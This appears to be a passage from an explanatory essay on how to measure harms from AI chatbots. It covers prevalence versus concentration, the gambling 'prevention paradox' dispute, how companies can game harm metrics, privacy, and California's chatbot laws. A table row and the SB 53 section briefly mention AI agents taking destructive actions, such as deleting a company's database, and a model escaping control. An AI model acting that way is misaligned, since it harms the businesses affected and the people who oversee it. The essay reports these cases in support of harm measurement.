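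These are still measures of use, so the company has to tie them to an outcome. It could ask a random sample of teenagers, plus extra teenagers from the top 1% by night-time hours, how long they slept and whether they fell asleep in class. If those above the threshold sleep as well as everyone else, the threshold is wrong. Heavy use and harm can overlap only partly. In a Finnish study that Kesaite and colleagues describe, the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most included only 46% of problem gamblers, and only 29% of those top spenders were problem gamblers.

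The company should write down its definitions before it sees any results, and it should follow everyone who used the app in March, including those who later stop using it.

### Seven harms

The table applies this procedure to seven harms. The second column gives the measure most worth adding to a simple count of cases, except in the last row, where prevalence is the best choice.

| Harm | Best measure | Data needed | Who holds the data | Likeliest false alarm |
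|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | New crises per month, and the share of people who have another within 30 days | Conversations linked by user; a survey of how many people in crisis tell the chatbot | Company; survey researchers | More users disclose a crisis, or the detector improves |
| Delusions | Number of days that delusional conversations continue, and hospital admissions | Chat logs; standard questions in clinical records | Company; hospitals | Fiction and role-play, or people who were already ill |
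| Dependence on a companion | Fall in time spent with other people, by band of use | Repeated surveys linked to hours of use | Users; company | A bereavement or job loss that raises use and reduces company |
| Overspending | Total net spending above a set share of income, with the number of people above it | Payments, refunds and income | Banks; app stores; company | Business purchases, or refunds that nobody subtracted |
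| Children's lost sleep | Excess night-time hours on school nights, by age | Time stamps, time zone and age; a sleep survey | Company; families | School holidays, or a parent using the child's account |
| Destructive agent actions | Total, largest and unrecovered losses per million tasks | Activity logs, permissions and costs | Agent's developer; affected businesses; cloud hosts | One very large loss in an otherwise ordinary year |
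| Slightly wrong advice | Share of answers that are wrong, and share of users who receive one | A random sample of answers that experts have graded | Company; researchers with donated chats | Stricter grading, or harder questions |

For suicidal crisis, the company should keep tracking the overall rate as well as repeated crises. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* warns against focusing only on high-risk people, because more deaths may be preventable in the wider population. A company that tracked only users with several crises could miss a change in its chatbot's advice that slightly raised the risk for everyone else.

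Hospital admissions are a slow and incomplete measure of delusions, but they are much harder to confuse with fiction than chat logs are. In chat logs, the number of days a belief persists helps to separate delusion from fiction, since a character in a novel may hold a belief only until the chapter ends. A long role-play would still look like a persistent delusion, so reviewers need to read a sample of the flagged conversations.

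### The case against watching the tail

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk, which is known as the prevention paradox. In his example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk but had half of the affected babies, because they had so many of the births. Mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

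Suppose a chatbot has a million light users, of whom 0.1% suffer a certain harm, and 20,000 heavy users, of whom 2% do. The light users account for 1,000 cases and the heavy users for 400. Heavy users are 20 times as likely to suffer harm, but a company that protected every one of them would still leave 71% of the cases. Reducing the light users' risk by 40% would also prevent 400 cases.

Heavy users account for most cases only if their relative risk exceeds the number of light users per heavy user, which is 50 here. If heavy users are the top 10%, their risk has to be more than nine times everyone else's, and if they are the top 1%, more than 99 times.

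A tail measure would also miss a change among the light users. If their risk rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, 500 more cases would occur and overall prevalence would rise from 0.137% to 0.186%, but the rate among heavy users would still be 2%.

Prevalence is the right main measure when a harm is spread widely across users and each case is about equally bad. Slightly wrong advice is one example, since a person who asks one question about a medicine can get the same wrong answer as someone who asks fifty. The argument for prevalence is weaker when heavy users suffer worse cases. Suppose heavy users have 400 cases and light users have 1,000. If the heavy users' cases were on average three times as severe, heavy users would bear more of the harm, by 1,200 to 1,000 when weighted by severity.

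False alarms can outnumber true cases of a rare harm, so a company should also have reviewers check a sample of the cases flagged among light users before it concludes that most harm falls on light users.

Protections that apply to everyone can help heavy users too. Kesaite and colleagues report that after Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006, young people who gambled at low, intermediate and high levels all gambled less often. They also describe an earlier review in which 11 of 12 studies found that populations that gamble more have more excessive or problem gambling. Average use may therefore give an early sign of problems among the heaviest users.

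### The dispute over gambling harm

Gambling researchers have argued for a decade about whether most harm falls on low-risk gamblers. The dispute grew out of a 2016 study in Victoria, Australia, in which researchers asked over 2,000 gamblers about 72 possible harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy. Participants also judged how many years out of ten they would give up to be free of the harms they reported. The researchers multiplied the harm per person by the number of people in each risk group, and attributed 85% of the total to low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers.

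The psychologist Paul Delfabbro has led the criticism. In *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, Delfabbro and King (2017) objected that such studies count very mild effects as harm. They also objected to yes-or-no answers, which understate how often problem gamblers suffer, because someone who argues with their partner every night gives the same "yes" as someone who argued once.

Many of the mildest items also look like ordinary effects of any hobby. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) note that the items low-risk gamblers chose most often seem to describe time or money diverted from other things. In a survey of 5,076 Australian online bettors, the most common harm was having less spending money, which 23.5% reported. Buying a season ticket to a football club has the same effect.

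In *Understanding Gambling Harm*, an article for IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, Delfabbro also questions adding mild and severe harms together. Fifty people with one unit of harm each have a total of 50, while three people with eight units each total 24. Delfabbro compares this to setting 50 sneezes against one case of flu. Which group has the higher total depends on how much weight the worst cases get. If an analyst squared each person's score, as squared depth does with excess spending, the first group's total would stay at 50 and the second's would rise to 192.

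In Delfabbro's example from Tasmania, recreational gamblers averaged only 0.05 out of 10 on a scale of harms, but there were so many of them that their total harm exceeded that of moderate-risk and problem gamblers combined.

Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that their method already allows for trivial harms, because people can answer that an effect did not reduce their quality of life at all. They think gamblers and experts can judge this better than researchers who decide in advance which harms are bad enough to count. They accept that stigma may lead people to overrate mild harms, and that a balanced picture would include the benefits of gambling.

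There is also evidence that the mild items matter. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 1,742 people in Victoria that examined five items critics had dismissed. People who reported any of the five had lower well-being and more distress than those who reported none. This is an association, and unhappy people may be more likely to regret their gambling.

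In a later study, *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, Browne and Rockloff (2018) avoided the problem of weights by counting each of the 72 harms separately. They surveyed 1,524 gamblers and found that, for most harms, more cases occurred outside the problem-gambling group than within it. This was true of serious harms such as losing a job, the end of a relationship and domestic violence, though not of some rare and severe ones. This is stronger evidence than the weighted totals, because losing a job is serious whoever it happens to. But respondents judged for themselves whether gambling was the cause, and a small share of mistaken answers in a large group can outnumber the true cases in a small one.

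The answer also depends on where researchers draw the line between groups. Browne and colleagues report one Australian estimate in which low-risk gamblers accounted for 46.2% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers for 38.5% and problem gamblers for 15.3%. The lower-risk share is therefore 84.7% if it includes moderate-risk gamblers, but 46.2% if they are grouped with problem gamblers, as in the French and Québec spending studies.

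The choice of harms matters just as much. Problem gamblers accounted for about half of the harms in a New South Wales survey that asked only about moderate and severe ones, but for 17.8% of the lost quality of life in a Tasmanian survey with milder items. In Finland, most financial, emotional and work-related harms fell on people with better control over their gambling, while most harms to health and relationships fell on those with worse control. Browne and colleagues conclude that a selective analyst can get almost any answer by choosing which outcomes to count.

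Both sides agree that harm is a matter of degree and that problem gamblers suffer the most harm per person. For AI systems, the practical lesson is to publish the number of cases at each level of severity within each band of use before combining them into a total. Readers could then see whether light users account for most of the severe harms, such as lost jobs, or only for most of the mild ones, such as regret.

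### How companies can improve the figure without reducing harm

Any measure that affects a company's reputation or legal position gives the company a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. Suppose an app limits teenagers to two hours a day, and 1,000 of them used to spend five hours a day on it. Their recorded use falls by 60%, but if they spend the other three hours on a rival app, their total use hasn't changed. This is a realistic concern, since British gamblers in the heaviest groups used several companies each.

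A company cannot detect this from its own logs, so researchers would have to survey users about other apps or, with permission, collect screen-time records from their phones before and after the limit begins.

A cap also makes a tail measure less informative. Sweden rationed alcohol to individuals from 1919 to 1955. Kesaite and colleagues explain that under this kind of rationing, total drinking can vary a great deal but excessive drinking cannot vary as much. If a chatbot has a two-hour cap, the top 1% of users will use it for about two hours whether everyone else uses it for ten minutes or ninety. The company should then report average use and the share of users who reach the cap.

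Some definitions are easy to get around. If a company reports how many people use a chatbot for over three hours without a break, a five-minute pause can split a night of almost six hours into two sessions of under three hours without changing the total hours of use. A company could also close the accounts of its most distressed users, which would lower both prevalence and depth but leave those people without the service and perhaps without help. Following a fixed cohort reveals this only if the company reports the accounts it closed separately from those of users who left voluntarily.

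Publishing a count together with a depth measure makes it harder for a company to improve its figures by helping only the people just above the threshold, because that barely reduces the total excess. An outside auditor should still check the definitions, because the company can lower both figures by quietly raising the threshold.

### Measuring people without exposing them

To tell whether forty crises involved one person or forty, a company has to link conversations by user. Even without the text of the conversations, a linked record showing that a named person was suicidal in March could do serious damage if someone stole it or a court ordered its release. People who know that a company keeps such records may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would lower the detected rate without changing the number of crises.

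A company can reduce the risk by keeping less data. It could run a detector each day, store only a score under a random code, delete the codes after 90 days and publish totals. This would let it count repeated crises within those 90 days, but not follow people for years. For longer studies, it could recruit volunteers who agree to have their data linked over time.

Published totals can expose people too. A table showing one case among 13-year-old girls in a small town may identify the girl. To reduce this risk, companies can merge small groups or add random noise to each figure. Noise of about ten barely affects a count of 1,000 but makes a count of 12 almost useless. The smallest groups, which include much of the tail, are therefore the hardest to report on safely.

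Depth is harder to protect than a count. One person changes a count by at most one, but someone with 100 excess hours changes the total excess by 100, so hiding whether that person is in the data takes about 100 times as much noise. The company could instead publish how many people exceed each of several thresholds, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours. Each person changes each count by at most one, and readers can still see whether the tail is growing. This is better than treating everyone above 20 hours as having exactly 20, which would conceal the heaviest use.

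Some questions need individual records, such as whether long hours of use come before a delusion or after it. Vetted access lets approved researchers analyse these records on a secure system and take away only tables that staff have checked for identifying details. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model by requiring very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, including risks to mental health. A small companion app would be exempt even if its users were in more danger than those of a large platform.

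### What the law makes companies count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

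The number of notifications measures neither depth nor concentration. An operator that issued 10,000 notifications to 9,000 people one year and 10,000 to 2,000 people the next would report the same figure twice. The report also omits the number of users, so readers can't calculate a rate from it alone. As with OpenAI's rates, a change in the count might also come from a change in the detector.

According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits. The count of times the chatbot raised the subject would have been especially useful because it measures something the chatbot does. The final law still requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring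 suicidal thoughts, but the annual report does not include the results.

SB 243 also requires operators to send break reminders at least every three hours during continuing conversations with users they know to be minors. Although the law doesn't require it, an operator could easily count how many minors reach a first, second or third reminder in one sitting. If reminders come every three hours, these counts would show how many minors talk for at least three, six or nine hours.

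In September 2026, California added SB 1119, which imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The alerts may save lives, but they may also discourage some teenagers from writing about suicide, so a drop in SB 243 notifications after the new law takes effect will be hard to interpret.

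Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. An operator that chooses the second option may protect children well but cannot calculate separate rates for them.

SB 1119 requires independent audits of operators' compliance. According to GovBuddy's summary, *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports will remain confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. That annual report could reveal depth or concentration if auditors collect comparable figures, but compliance audits may record only whether an operator has the required safeguards. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) also listed a public incident reporting mechanism among the bill's provisions. Incident reports could add detail about severity, but they could not provide a rate.

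Rules for the most powerful AI models focus on much larger disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The damage from the deletion of PocketOS's database would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold, and thousands of similar losses at different companies would not be counted together as one reportable catastrophe.

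The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could show how severe each harm was, but only if someone first connects the harm to the model. Without usage figures, counts of these reports would have the same weaknesses as other incident counts.

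California could make its notification count much more informative by adding three figures: the total number of users, the number of people who received at least one notification, and the number who received five or more. None of these would identify anyone. But SB 243 limits official reports to the information it lists, so legislators would have to amend the law before operators could include these figures.
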